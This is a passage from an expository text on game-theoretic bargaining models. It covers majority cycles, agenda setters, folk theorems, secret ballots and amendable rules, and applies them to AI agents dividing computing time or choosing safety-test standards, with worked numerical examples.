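| (100, 45) | 84 | 32 | 61 |

F and H prefer the second package to the first. G and H prefer the third to the second, and F and G prefer the fourth to the third. After three votes, all three agents are worse off than at the start.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that only very special preferences avoid this. As Duggan and Ma summarise his theorem, when the number of voters is odd, a package in the majority core must be some voter's ideal point. If no one else shares that ideal point, the other voters must form pairs in which the two voters want to move the package in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one voter's preferences is enough to break this balance. Norman Schofield proved in 1983 that with two or more parts and an odd number of voters, almost all combinations of preferences leave the core empty. With an even number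 of at least four voters, the same is true for three or more parts. Requiring more votes can help, but according to Banks and Duggan, later work found that the core is typically empty under any rule short of unanimity if the package has enough parts.

Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 and 1979 that majority cycles typically run through the whole set of possible packages. Someone who controls the order of votes can therefore lead a group from any package to any other, including their own ideal point. But Duggan and Ma point out that this works only on naive voters, who compare the two packages in front of them without considering the next vote. In the table, H gains from the first two votes and loses from the third. If H had foreseen the third vote, it would have kept (50, 20).

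### What bargaining still predicts

Even when the core is empty, the bargaining model limits what can happen, because the first package to pass ends the game. Banks and Duggan show that a stationary equilibrium without delay always exists, for any number of parts. With risk-averse agents, majority rule and two or more parts, delay almost never occurs in any stationary equilibrium. But patience no longer narrows the outcomes to one, the way it did on a line.

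Take three agents whose ideal packages are all at a distance of 1 from one another, with squared-distance losses and equal chances of proposing. A proposer needs one partner. It picks either of the other two at random and offers a package on the straight line between their ideal points, as close to its own as the partner will accept. Suppose this package is at a distance *t* from the proposer and 1 − *t* from the partner. If the partner is perfectly patient, it accepts when its loss is no greater than its average loss over all the proposals it could face next:

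(1 − *t*)² = *t*² − *t* + 2/3

The solution is *t* = 1/3, so the group adopts one of six packages, each a third of the way from one agent's ideal point to another's. The proposer does well, its partner does about as well as it expected before the draw, and the third agent does badly. The six packages don't converge as the agents become more patient, because a proposer that finds one agent too demanding can turn to the other. In this respect, the bargaining resembles dividing computing time more than choosing a safety reserve.

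Under unanimity, a proposer has no such choice. The core contains every package in the triangle formed by the three ideal points. Banks and Duggan's result about patience applies again, so patient agents' proposals end up in or near that triangle.

### Side payments

A rule with only one number can gain a second part if the agents also divide something of value. Cardona and Ponsati cite a 2002 article by Jackson and Moselle on this case. In it, legislators decide by majority rule on a point on a line and the division of a private good at the same time. Jackson and Moselle were mainly interested in which coalitions form.

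An example shows why the median loses its special position. Suppose agents at 0, 0.5 and 1 with squared-distance losses have agreed on a rule of 0.5 and an equal split of a pot of money worth 0.3. The agent at 0 could instead propose a rule of 0.25 and a split that gives 0.2 to the median agent and 0.1 to itself. The median agent would lose 0.0625 on the rule but gain 0.1 from the pot. The agent at 0 would keep the same amount of money and gain 0.1875 on the rule, so both would vote for the change.

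Two partners who can settle any difference with money choose the number with the highest combined value to them. With squared distances, that is the midpoint between their ideal points. The median agent therefore agrees on 0.25 with the agent at 0 and on 0.75 with the agent at 1, even when the median agent is the proposer, because it does better to concede on the rule and keep more of the money. Only the two outer agents choose 0.5 when they bargain together.

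Patience doesn't guarantee the median outcome here either. If the pot is worth 1, the same value the median agent places on its ideal rule, there is a stationary equilibrium in which almost perfectly patient agents adopt 0.5 about 43 percent of the time and 0.25 or 0.75 the rest of the time. Developers negotiating a safety standard may have many things to trade, such as access to computing power or a share of testing costs. If they do, the median standard is a poor prediction even when the standard is a single number.

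### A permanent agenda setter with several parts to offer

Patience gives a permanent agenda setter no extra power when the options lie on a line, but Duggan and Ma prove that it can give the setter almost total control over the outcome when a rule has several parts.

Suppose an orchestrator and two worker agents share 1,000 hours of computing time a week. Under the current division, the orchestrator gets 400 hours and each worker gets 300. Only the orchestrator can propose a new permanent division, and it needs one worker's vote besides its own. The current division stays in force until a proposal passes.

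If the orchestrator could make only one offer, it would give 300 hours to one worker and nothing to the other, and keep 700. If it can keep making offers, it chooses which worker to include at random each time. Let *z* be the number of hours it offers. A worker that rejects the offer keeps its 300 hours for one more round, and then has an even chance of getting either *z* or nothing. It therefore accepts if

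*z* ≥ (1 − δ) × 300 + δ × *z*/2

The lowest offer that passes is

*z* = 300 × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ/2)

| δ | Hours for the included worker | Hours for the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 945 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 994 |

A worker with a δ of 0.99 accepts 6 hours in place of 300. If it refuses, the one extra round with 300 hours counts for only 1 percent of its future, or 3 hours. The remaining 99 percent depends on the next proposal, in which it expects 3 hours. The worker accepts because a later proposal could give it nothing. A more patient worker gives this threat more weight, so the current division protects it less.

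When a rule has several parts, the setter can threaten voters by alternating between packages that satisfy different coalitions, because each package is bad for the voters it leaves out. The setter has no such threat when the options lie on a line, because it would only make the same proposal again.

The same thing can happen when there is no resource to divide. In one of Duggan and Ma's examples, a setter proposes a package of two numbers and needs the vote of one of two voters. Suppose the setter's ideal point is (0, 1), the voters' ideal points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the status quo is (0, 0), and losses grow with the square of the distance. With a single offer, the setter gets a package 0.41 from its ideal point. If the game continues after a rejection, the distance falls to 0.06 with δ = 0.9 and 0.007 with δ = 0.99, and the voters accept packages that are worse for both of them than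 the status quo.

With more voters, the result depends on how many parts the package has. Duggan and Ma show that, as voters become patient, the setter's proposals approach either its ideal point or a package in what they call the *constrained core*. A package is in the constrained core if no winning coalition would unanimously support changing it in any direction that neither helps nor hurts the setter at first. If the package has two parts, these changes lie on a line, where majority rule has a median, but if it has three, they lie on a plane, where majority rule usually has no core.

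So with majority rule, an odd number of voters and at least three parts, the constrained core is empty for almost all preferences, and patient voters end up with the setter's ideal point. The same is true for any other quota short of unanimity once there are enough parts. Duggan and Ma also prove that repeating the game never makes the setter worse off than a single offer. The setter has to randomise its proposals whenever repetition makes it better off.

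Patient worker agents may therefore worsen the outcome when an operator gives one orchestrator the sole right to propose, although patience protects the median when every agent can propose. If the agents are dividing a resource, requiring every worker's consent prevents this, because the orchestrator can't leave anyone out and each worker keeps as much as the status quo gives it at every δ.

The two workers in the example could also protect themselves by agreeing to refuse anything below 300 hours. But each would gain by breaking the agreement if the orchestrator offered it slightly less, because otherwise it would have to wait for a proposal that might favour the other worker. To enforce the agreement, the workers would need to punish each other for past votes, which stationary strategies don't allow.

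## Many equilibria and how one is selected

Most of the predictions so far come from stationary equilibria, in which agents ignore past rounds. Agents that remember who proposed what and who voted for it can reward and punish each other. If they are patient, they can then sustain any division of a resource and, under one common way of voting, any number on a line. To predict an outcome, we need a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

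### Punishing a proposer

Baron and Ferejohn proved a folk theorem for their own model. With at least five agents, any division can be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is below 1 and above

(*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1))

This bound is 0.875 for five agents, 0.75 for seven and 0.53 for 51. It approaches one half as the group grows, so larger groups need less patience.

*Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), a set of class notes on the article, describes the strategies. Suppose the five agents that share 1,000 hours of computing time all expect E to get everything.

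1. Every proposer offers all 1,000 hours to E, and everyone votes yes. If the proposal fails anyway, the next proposer makes it again.
2. If a proposer offers any other division, a majority votes no.
3. The next proposer then offers a division that gives the deviant nothing and makes that majority glad it voted no. If the next proposer refuses to do this, the others punish it in the same way.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and A proposes 400 hours for itself and 300 each for B and C. B, D and E vote no, because the next proposer will offer 400 hours to B and 300 each to D and E. B values 400 hours next round at 360 now, more than the 300 A offered. A ends up with nothing, the same as if it had followed the plan.

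A could try to make its proposal harder to reject by keeping only 40 hours and offering the other four 240 each. Three of them have to vote no to defeat it, and the next proposer can give those three at most 333 hours each. With δ = 0.9, that is worth 300 now, so they reject A's offer. With δ = 0.7, it is worth only 233, so they would accept 240 and A would keep its 40 hours.

In a group of three, this kind of punishment can't enforce every division, even with a high δ. If A keeps 90 hours and offers the other two 455 each, it needs only one of their votes, so the punishment works only if both vote no. The next proposer can reward them with at most 1,000 hours in total, or 500 each. With δ = 0.9, 500 hours next round are worth only 450 now, less than the 455 A offers, so at least one of them accepts. In general, A can secure almost a share of 1 − δ this way. That share shrinks to zero as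 the agents become more patient, which may be why Cho and Duggan describe the theorem as covering three or more very patient agents, although the stated bound requires five.

*Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining* (Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, 2018) examines how far subgame perfect equilibria in groups of three can explain the laboratory results that don't fit the stationary equilibrium.

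The class notes raise two objections to the punishment strategies. First, agents need to know the complete history, which is unrealistic if δ represents the chance of re-election and new members don't know what happened before they arrived. Second, the threat of punishment is only weakly credible if an agent has nothing to gain from carrying it out. In the example, C gets nothing from the division that punishes A, so if C is the next proposer, it does no better by proposing that division than by refusing and being punished itself.

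### Any number on the line

Cho and Duggan's 2009 theorem says that patient agents who choose a number and vote one after another end up near the median, even if they react to the past. But *A folk theorem for the one-dimensional spatial bargaining model* (Cho and Duggan, 2015) shows that patient agents can sustain any rule on the line if they all vote at the same time, everyone can then see each vote, and no agent can impose a choice alone. With a bad status quo, agents can do so at any δ above zero.

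The three agents have ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 and squared-distance losses, and the status quo is worth nothing to any of them. If they all expect the rule to be 0.9, every proposer proposes 0.9 and everyone votes yes. If a proposer proposes another number, such as 0.5, all three vote no, and the next proposer returns to 0.9.

The agents at 0 and 0.5 both prefer 0.5 to 0.9, and their two votes would be enough to pass 0.5. But each expects the other to vote no, and a single yes vote does not change the result.

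Theorists normally exclude equilibria like this by assuming that agents vote as if their own vote were decisive. More precisely, an agent doesn't cast a vote if the opposite vote would never be worse for it and would sometimes be better. In a stationary equilibrium, this assumption would require the median agent to vote for 0.5. Cho and Duggan get around it by making the next proposal depend on whether exactly one agent voted yes:

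- If an agent is the only one to vote for a wrong proposal, the next proposal moves slightly away from its ideal point. If the median agent alone votes for 0.5, for example, the next proposer names 0.91 instead of 0.9.
- If an agent is the only one to vote for the right proposal, the next proposal moves slightly towards its ideal point. If the median agent alone votes for 0.9, the next proposer names 0.89.

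If the other two vote no, the median agent is now strictly better off voting no to 0.5 and yes to 0.9, so the assumption no longer excludes either vote. When everyone follows the plan, neither the reward nor the punishment occurs.

Patience hardly matters here because one vote never changes the result, so even a tiny reward or punishment is enough to decide how an agent votes. The proposers have no reason to deviate either. The agent at 0 values the rule 0.9 at only 0.19, but if it proposes something else, it gets the same rule one round later, which is worth less whether δ is 0.99 or 0.1. In the stationary equilibrium with δ = 0.999, by contrast, no rule above 0.55 could pass.

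If an old rule stays in force during the talks, the agents do need patience. Suppose the old rule is 0.2. The agent at 0 much prefers it to 0.9, so it could make a proposal that is sure to fail in order to keep 0.2 for another round. With δ = 0.99, it gains about 0.008 by stalling this way. The others can deter it by moving the next proposal to 0.91, which lowers its payoff by about 0.018. With δ = 0.9, it gains about 0.077 by stalling, and the same punishment is too weak to deter it.

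The agents must also be willing to carry out the punishments, even when an agent has to propose its own punishment. Cho and Duggan write these requirements as a system of equations. They solve it for agents that do not discount the future, then show that a solution still exists when δ is close to 1.

### Voting one at a time

In the equilibrium at 0.9, the agents reject 0.5 because none of them can pass it alone. If they voted one after another, the median agent could vote yes first, and one more yes vote would then be enough. The agent at 0 could cast that vote and would get 0.5 instead of 0.9.

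In a stationary equilibrium, it makes no difference whether agents vote at the same time or in turn. But Cho and Duggan show that when agents react to past votes, even the order of voting can matter. In their example, five agents are numbered from left to right, so agent 3 is the median. The median rule can fail if they vote in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, but it passes if they vote in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, 5.

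The five agents with ideal points at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 illustrate this. An agent has proposed 40, and C votes yes first. If the proposal is rejected, what happens next depends on which three agents voted no. Cho and Duggan specify only how the agents rank the possible outcomes, and the table shows one set of numbers that fits those rankings. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between its ideal point and the rule, averaged over the two results for the coin toss.

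| Agents voting no | Outcome | A's loss | B's loss | D's loss | E's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three | 40 | 900 | 400 | 900 | 2,500 |
| A, B and D | 35 | 625 | 225 | 1,225 | 3,025 |
| B, D and E | 42 | 1,024 | 484 | 784 | 2,304 |
| A and E, with B or D | Coin toss between 25 and 95 | 3,725 | 2,825 | 1,325 | 2,125 |

Suppose the order is C, A, B, D, E. After C's yes vote, A and B vote no because they want 35. D would like 40 to pass, but if D votes yes, E has the deciding vote and will vote no to get the coin toss. D likes the coin toss even less than 35, so it votes no too. The proposal fails, although C, D and E all prefer 40 to the 35 that replaces it.

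Now suppose the order is C, A, D, B, E. A again votes no, but D votes before B. If D votes yes, B knows that voting no itself would leave the decision to E, which would choose the coin toss. B much prefers 40 to the coin toss, so it votes yes and 40 passes. D foresees this and votes yes.

In the voting order where 40 fails, the last two voters, D and E, are on the same side of the median, so a suitable promise to E can frighten D into voting no. In the order where 40 passes, the last two voters are on opposite sides of the median. As in the proof of the 2009 theorem, they would defeat 40 together only if its defeat would still lead to 40.

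Neither article discusses software, but the theorems suggest that even the way a program collects votes could affect the outcome. A program that asks all the agents for their votes in parallel, then writes the named votes to a shared log, meets the voting conditions of the 2015 theorem. A program that asks the agents one by one in a random order, and shows each one the earlier votes, is closer to the conditions under which patient agents settle on the median. A fixed order is simpler to program, but the 2009 theorem does not cover it.

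The theorem gives little guidance about agents that are copies of each other and expect to vote alike. The equilibrium at 0.9 only requires that no agent gain by changing its vote alone. If two of three agents are copies with an ideal point of 0.5, and each expects the other to vote exactly as it does, each may conclude that it can pass 0.5 by voting yes. Standard game theory rules out this reasoning because it treats the two votes as separate decisions.

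### Hiding individual votes

A secret ballot also removes the rewards and punishments that the equilibrium at 0.9 depends on. Cho and Duggan note that if agents can't see individual votes, later play can't depend on how each agent voted. Theorists can then go back to assuming that agents vote as if their own vote were decisive, and the median rule passes whenever someone proposes it.

An operator can keep a ballot secret more easily than a parliament can, by having the software publish only whether a proposal passed. But the ballot isn't secret if agents explain their votes in a shared conversation or can read the log files.

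A secret ballot would not make the division of a resource more predictable. In Baron and Ferejohn's construction, agents punish a proposer for its proposal, which everyone can see. The proposal determines which majority should reject it, so agents don't need to know who voted no.

### Simple strategies

One argument for expecting stationary play is that it is simple. Baron and Kalai (1990), in *Dividing a Cake by Majority*, represent strategies as automata, machines whose internal state changes as the game proceeds and determines the action taken. By their measure of complexity, the simplest equilibria of the division game are the ones Baron and Ferejohn found.

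The argument matters most when agents have to coordinate without a prior agreement. To play the equilibrium at 0.9, all three agents have to know that the number is 0.9 and not 0.8, and they have to agree on how far to move the next proposal after a lone yes vote. In a stationary equilibrium, by contrast, each agent can work out its strategy from the ideal points and the procedure. Cho and Duggan suggest that agents may therefore regard a stationary equilibrium as the obvious one to play. They add that long-standing institutions may develop norms that depend on the past.

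Complicated strategies may be very easy for software agents to follow, since a program can store thousands of past proposals and look them up instantly. But agents from different developers, meeting for the first time and unable to talk before they vote, could still have trouble settling on a scheme of rewards and punishments. Copies of one model could find it much easier, because the same training may have given them the same convention. These inferences from the theory suggest that simplicity is a better reason to expect stationary play in a mixed group than in a group of copies.

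People don't always choose the simplest equilibrium, even in short laboratory games. Baranski and Morton found that participants offered less to a previous proposer if they had voted against that person's proposal.

### Short memories

Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, proved that agents need to remember only one round to use punishment in a general class of bargaining games. If the agents are sufficiently patient, any possible agreement can be proposed and unanimously accepted in the first round, even though each agent's actions depend only on the current round and the one before. In an earlier working paper, *A Folk Theorem for Bargaining Games*, they note that the agents don't have to randomise or use a shared random signal.

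Okbay (2012), in *One-memory in multiperson bargaining*, reached the opposite conclusion for a version of Rubinstein's alternating-offers game with more than two players. If players are patient and have unlimited memory, every feasible division can be an equilibrium outcome, but Okbay proved that there is only one equilibrium when players have one-period memory. So whether a short memory makes the outcome predictable seems to depend on details of the game, and perhaps on what counts as one period of memory.

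Many software agents can see far more than one past round. An agent with a persistent log can read the complete history, and so can an agent that replaces it during the talks. This answers the class notes' objection about new members, at least when all agents can read the same log.

An operator could instead start every round with a new copy of each agent that knows the current proposal and nothing about earlier rounds, which would make the agents' strategies stationary by design. An agent would lose nothing by ignoring earlier rounds if the others ignored them too. But if separate firms ran the agents, each firm would need to trust that the others had erased their agents' records.

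### A known last round

*Legislative bargaining and coalition formation* (Norman 2002) shows that a known last round doesn't always rule out punishments and rewards in the Baron-Ferejohn model, even though they depend on future rounds. With three or more rounds, a range of divisions can be equilibrium outcomes, including some that give a share to more agents than the proposer needs. If the agents are patient and there are enough rounds, any division that gives every agent something is possible.

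An example with five agents, three rounds and δ = 0.9 shows why. In the last round, the proposer takes all 1,000 hours, because no one gets any if the proposal fails. In the second round, an agent therefore expects 200 hours from waiting, which discounting reduces to 180, so it will accept 180 hours now. The proposer gives 180 hours to each of two agents and keeps 640. It keeps the same amount whichever two it chooses, so its choice can depend on what happened in the first round.

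If the others have agreed to exclude A in the second round, A expects 0.2 × 640, or 128 hours, which is worth about 115 in the first round. If they have agreed to include A whenever they propose, it expects 272 hours, worth about 245. The fewest hours A will accept for its vote in the first round can therefore be anything from 115 to 245, depending on which convention the agents follow. With only two rounds, that minimum is always 180 hours, as in the stationary equilibrium.

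This freedom comes from exact ties between possible partners. If the five agents had slightly different chances of proposing in the last round, the minimum offers they would accept in the second round would differ. Each proposer would then choose the two partners who would accept the least, regardless of what had happened before. This suggests that a known last round helps least when the agents are identical copies with equal chances of proposing, because they are exactly tied.

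A last round limits the possible outcomes more when the agents choose a number. In the last round, agents cannot use a later proposal to reward or punish a vote. If each agent votes as if its own vote were decisive, the result of that round does not depend on earlier votes, apart from ties. Agents then cannot reward or punish votes in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The equilibrium at 0.9 therefore disappears, even if the votes are simultaneous and public.

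In the three-agent example with δ = 0.99, the outer agents can pass 0 and 1 in the last round. With one round to come, their proposals must be within 0.42 of the median. With ten to come, they must be within 0.18, which is close to the 0.17 in the stationary equilibrium with no last round. A long but finite series of rounds can therefore make the outcome predictable while keeping most of the benefit of patience.

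Even when software agents have a fixed budget of messages, the backward reasoning works only if every agent believes the limit is final. If the operator has extended the budget before, its agents may expect another round.

### What learning algorithms find

Theorists usually look for an equilibrium by reasoning about what each agent would do, but learning agents may reach one by trial and error. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) trained neural networks through *self-play*, in which agents play a game against each other repeatedly and adjust their strategies to increase their payoffs.

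The researchers first trained networks on games whose equilibria economists had already calculated, including auctions held one after another, elimination contests and competition between firms that set prices in turn. The networks learned strategies close to those equilibria. The researchers then dropped some standard assumptions and found equilibria that nobody had calculated. In sequential auctions, they also found equilibria in which bidders with the same prior information followed different strategies. The same game can therefore have several equilibria that learning agents could reach.

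Learning agents that reach an equilibrium in these games may not reach one in others. Pieroth and colleagues cite results showing that learning can cycle or become chaotic, and that in some games no learning process reliably reaches an equilibrium. The games they study have a small, fixed number of stages and don't involve voting on a common rule, so their results don't show whether learning agents would settle on the median, another stationary outcome or a scheme of punishments.

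The design of the learning agents could partly determine in advance which equilibrium they reach. A network that receives only the current proposal as input can't learn to punish past behaviour. Adding a list of named votes to the input would make this possible, though the theory doesn't imply that the network will learn to do it.

Random experimentation might also make it harder to learn an equilibrium like the one at 0.9. That equilibrium depends on a single yes vote never being enough to pass 0.5, but agents that are still learning sometimes vote at random. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two non-median agents each vote yes to 0.5 by mistake with the same small probability. If the median agent votes yes, it gets its ideal point whenever at least one of the others makes this mistake. If neither does, the next proposal moves from 0.9 to 0.91.

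At an error rate of about 1.5 percent, the chance of passing 0.5 makes up for the risk of punishment. At higher rates, the median agent does better by voting yes, so the plan fails. With a larger punishment, the plan would withstand more errors. This calculation covers only one example and does not simulate learning, but it gives some reason to doubt that agents that experiment with their votes would learn to reject the median rule unanimously.

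## Rules that can be amended later

In the models so far, bargaining ends when a proposal passes, but a group can usually reopen a rule. Agents that reserve 40 percent of a cluster for safety testing this month can vote next month on cutting that share to 30 percent. Economists call this bargaining with an *endogenous status quo*, because the group's last decision determines what applies if the next proposal fails. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys the theory.

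The agents propose and vote as before. If a proposal passes, it applies for one round and then becomes the status quo for the next. If it fails, the old rule stays in force for another round. The game never ends, and an agent's payoff is the total value it gets from the rules in force across all rounds, with later rounds discounted by δ.

An agent therefore has to judge a proposal partly by what it makes possible later. It may reject a rule it likes because that rule would be a bad starting point for the next vote. Most of the results below concern equilibria in which proposals and votes depend only on the current status quo, the counterpart of stationary equilibria in the earlier models.

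### Short-sighted agents

Suppose agents with ideal points at 0, 0.5 and 1 care only about the current round, and the status quo is 0.8. As with a single agenda setter, the median agent accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so the agent at 0 proposes 0.2. The agent at 1 can't get a rule above 0.8 accepted, so it leaves the rule alone. Once the rule is 0.2, the agent at 1 can move it back by proposing 0.8, which the median agent also accepts.

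The rule jumps between 0.2 and 0.8 until the draw picks the median agent, which proposes 0.5. After that, no majority wants to change it. With equal recognition probabilities, the chance that the group has reached 0.5 by round *T* is

1 − (2/3)^*T*

If the median agent has a one-in-three chance of proposing in each round, the chance that it has proposed at least once is 87 percent after five rounds and 98 percent after ten. If it has only a one-in-20 chance in each round, the chance after ten rounds is 40 percent. If it never proposes, the rule can alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

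When agents can amend the rule, even completely impatient agents reach the median, because the median agent can accept 0.2 today and replace it later. When the first agreement was final, the median agent needed patience to hold out for a rule near 0.5.

A *sunset clause*, which makes a rule lapse on a set date, can undo this. If every rule lapses after one round and the default returns to 0.8, the group adopts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 a third of the time each, forever. Looking ahead doesn't help, because today's rule no longer affects tomorrow's default.

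### Agents that plan ahead

Baron proved in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996) that the rule also converges to the median when agents plan ahead. He assumed an odd number of agents with equal chances of proposing, a common discount factor, simple majority voting, and strictly concave, differentiable utilities over a single number. Before the rule reaches the median, agents choose rules partly to limit the changes that later proposers can make.

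The three agents show how this works. Suppose the agent at 1 passes a rule at a distance *d* above the median. When the agent at 0 gets its turn, it can answer with a rule *d* below the median. Raising *d* slightly brings the current rule closer to 1, which is worth 2(0.5 − *d*) per unit to the agent at 1 with squared-distance losses. But until the median agent proposes, later rules will be *d* above or below 0.5 with equal probability. The agent's average loss in those rounds is 0.25 + *d*², which rises by 2*d* per unit. The expected number of such rounds, after discounting, is 2δ/(3 − 2δ). The gain and the cost balance when

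2(0.5 − *d*) = 2*d* × 2δ/(3 − 2δ)

which gives

*d* = 0.5 − δ/3

The agent at 1 therefore proposes 0.7 when δ = 0.9, even when the status quo is 0.8 and the agent could keep it. When δ is close to 1, the agent proposes about 0.67.

Kalandrakis (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in the dynamic one-dimensional bargaining model*, shows that only one of the outer agents holds back in this way. If the agent at 1 replies to any extreme rule with 0.7, the agent at 0 has no reason to be moderate, because 0.1 and 0.2 lead to the same reply. In a mirror-image equilibrium, only the agent at 0 holds back. In both equilibria, the median agent gets 0.5 adopted as soon as it has a turn, so planning ahead changes the rules adopted before the median is reached but not how long it takes to reach it.

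Kalandrakis also finds an equilibrium that treats both sides alike, in which the group can pass rules that are worse for everyone than an available alternative. Suppose rules above 1 are possible, the status quo is 1.1 and δ is 0.9. All three agents prefer 1 to 1.1 in the current round, but the agent at 1 keeps 1.1 with probability one third and proposes 0.7 otherwise. It is willing to keep 1.1 because the agent at 0 is more likely to reply with a moderate proposal when the existing rule is more extreme, which makes up for the immediate loss. The waste is temporary, since the median agent eventually proposes 0.5 here too.

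Groups of more than three agents may have no equilibrium of the kind Baron described. Kalandrakis reads Zapal's *Simple Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Spatial Legislative Bargaining* as strong evidence of this. The paper constructs equilibria from the points that agents aim for once they take later rounds into account.

### When circumstances change

In Baron's model, each agent's preferences stay fixed. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, let preferences change over time and find that agents then disagree more often than they would with a fixed status quo. Under certain conditions, the agents never change the rule.

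Suppose two developers, F and G, choose each year between a strict safety test and a light one, and both must agree to a change. The risk from new models is high, medium or low with equal probability each year. The table shows how much more each developer values the strict test than the light one.

| Risk | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 1 | −1 |
| Low | −0.4 | −2.4 |

If each year's choice had no effect on later years, F and G would agree on the strict test when the risk is high and the light test when it is low. Suppose the strict test is in force, the risk is low and δ is 0.9. F would gain 0.4 this year by accepting the light test. But the light test would then be the default, and G would keep it in any medium-risk year that followed. Even if G always agreed to restore the strict test in high-risk years, the change would lower F's expected future value by about 0.43,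 so F refuses. By the same reasoning, G refuses to adopt the strict test when the risk is high. Because each expects the other to refuse, each loses even more by giving way, and whichever test they start with stays in force.

A sunset clause solves this problem. If the rule reverts to the light test every year, the developers adopt the strict test whenever the risk is high, because doing so doesn't bind G in later years. Their combined value is then about 0.93 a year higher than if either test were permanent. F might still oppose the clause if the strict test is already in force, because the clause would lower F's average yearly gain over the light test from 1 to 0.8.

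Dziuda and Loeper see results like this as an argument for sunset clauses and simple majority voting. The argument is weaker when preferences are stable and the choice is a single number, because a sunset clause can then repeatedly remove a median rule that would otherwise last.

### Dividing a new sum every round

Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, applied the same procedure to dividing a sum. Three agents divide a new sum each round, such as 1,000 hours of computing time each week, and the previous round's division applies if the proposal fails. The agents eventually reach a point where each round's proposer takes everything, rather than settling on a compromise.

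An earlier draft, *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001), works backwards from that point. If A got all 1,000 hours last week, B and C would get nothing under the status quo. The next proposer can therefore take all 1,000 hours with the vote of another agent that has nothing to lose.

Suppose last week's division was 700 hours for A, 300 for B and none for C. If A or B proposes, it takes all 1,000 hours with C's vote. C gets nothing this week whether the proposal passes or fails, but if it passes, C can take everything when its turn to propose comes. With δ = 0.9, that gain is worth about 99 hours to C. If C proposes, it gives B 300 hours, keeps 700 and leaves A with nothing.

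From a division like this one, there is a two in three chance each week that one agent takes everything. Even if all three agents start with some hours, it takes at most two and a half weeks on average for one agent to take everything. After that, each agent gets 1,000 hours in a third of the weeks and none in the others. This holds at every discount factor, and the long-run pattern is the same as for agents that ignore the future.

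Earlier work had suggested otherwise. In 1999, Baron and Michael Herron calculated numerical solutions for three agents choosing two numbers over a limited number of rounds, and found that more patience and more rounds moved the outcomes towards the centre. Kalandrakis's *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (2007) extended the opposite result, for division problems, to larger committees and to agents with unequal chances of being chosen to propose.

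A sunset clause with an equal split as the default would limit the proposer. Each agent would get a third of the hours if the proposal failed, so the proposer would have to give one partner 333 hours and could keep only 667. The remaining agent would still get nothing. If the vote also had to be unanimous, no agent could end up with less than an equal share.

### Many places to come to rest

There are other equilibria besides Kalandrakis's. Anesi and Duggan (2016), in *Existence and Indeterminacy of Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, show that when rules have enough parts, patient agents can often settle close to almost any rule. The following example applies their construction to the 1,000 hours, with δ = 0.99.

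| Division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by A | 610 | 280 | 110 |
| Proposed by B | 610 | 310 | 80 |
| Proposed by C | 580 | 310 | 110 |

Each agent gets its higher amount in two of the divisions and its lower amount in the third. Once one of these divisions is in force, it stays. Suppose A's division is in force. B gets its lower amount and would like a change, but it needs a vote from A or C. Both already get their higher amounts, so they would gain nothing from a change, and an indifferent agent votes no in this equilibrium.

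C would refuse any division B offered that is not in the table, even one that gave C all 1,000 hours. The next proposer would bring the group back to one of the three divisions, and C would then expect 100 hours a week instead of 110. Even including the week with 1,000 hours, C's average discounted payoff would be 109 hours, still less than 110. A would refuse any such offer for the same reason.

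The group therefore stays close to a 600/300/100 division forever, although the same agents could also follow Kalandrakis's equilibrium and take everything in turn. Small changes to the numbers in the table give infinitely many other equilibria. Agents need to know only which rule is in force to sustain this many divisions, whereas in one-time bargaining they had to remember past behaviour.

Anesi and Duggan prove this for any voting rule that gives no agent a veto. One of their conditions is that small changes to the shared rule can raise or lower each agent's payoff independently of the others'. An alternative condition covers cases like the three developers choosing a test score and a cost share. If the developers are patient enough, they could settle near any package inside the triangle formed by their ideal packages. Both conditions require the number of parts in the shared rule to be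 at least the number of agents minus one, so they don't apply to three agents choosing a single number.

The result makes predictions based on a single equilibrium, including Kalandrakis's, less reliable. It is also a reason for operators to limit amendments to one number at a time, so that each vote is a choice along a single line. Agents that plan ahead could still link a vote on one number to a later vote on another.

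### Vetoes and permanent agenda setters

Vetoes make it easier to predict where a group will stop. In *Dynamic Bargaining and Stability with Veto Players* (2016), Anesi and Duggan consider a finite list of rules and agents that are never indifferent between any two rules. Without a veto, a group may never settle. In one of their examples, three agents vote by majority on three rules and cycle through them forever, changing the rule in two rounds out of three.

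If the agents are patient, a veto holder that sometimes proposes keeps the group from repeatedly returning to rules it has left, because the veto holder won't approve a change that lowers its expected payoff. The starting rule determines the final rule, though different starting rules may lead to different final rules.

If the veto holders can pass a proposal without any other votes, the group stops at a rule exactly when the veto holders would not unanimously replace it. If they also need another vote, an agent may help pass a rule it dislikes. In a four-agent example, two veto holders want to replace the old rule, while the other two agents prefer to keep it. Those two agents vote for the replacement anyway, because each fears that the other will otherwise help pass something even worse.

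A permanent agenda setter acts much like a veto holder, since nothing changes unless it proposes a change. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong studied this case in 2011 and 2012 and found that, with patient agents, the possible final rules form a *stable set*. No winning coalition that includes the setter prefers one rule in the set to another, but for every rule outside the set, some such coalition prefers a rule inside it. Anesi and Duggan extended the result to every voting rule and to agents that randomise.

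The right to reopen a decision can protect the other agents. The orchestrator has 400 hours a week, two workers have 300 each, and the orchestrator needs one worker's vote. When a new division was permanent, a worker with a δ of 0.99 accepted 6 hours. Suppose instead that the orchestrator can change the division every week, in blocks of 100 hours, and that an indifferent worker votes yes.

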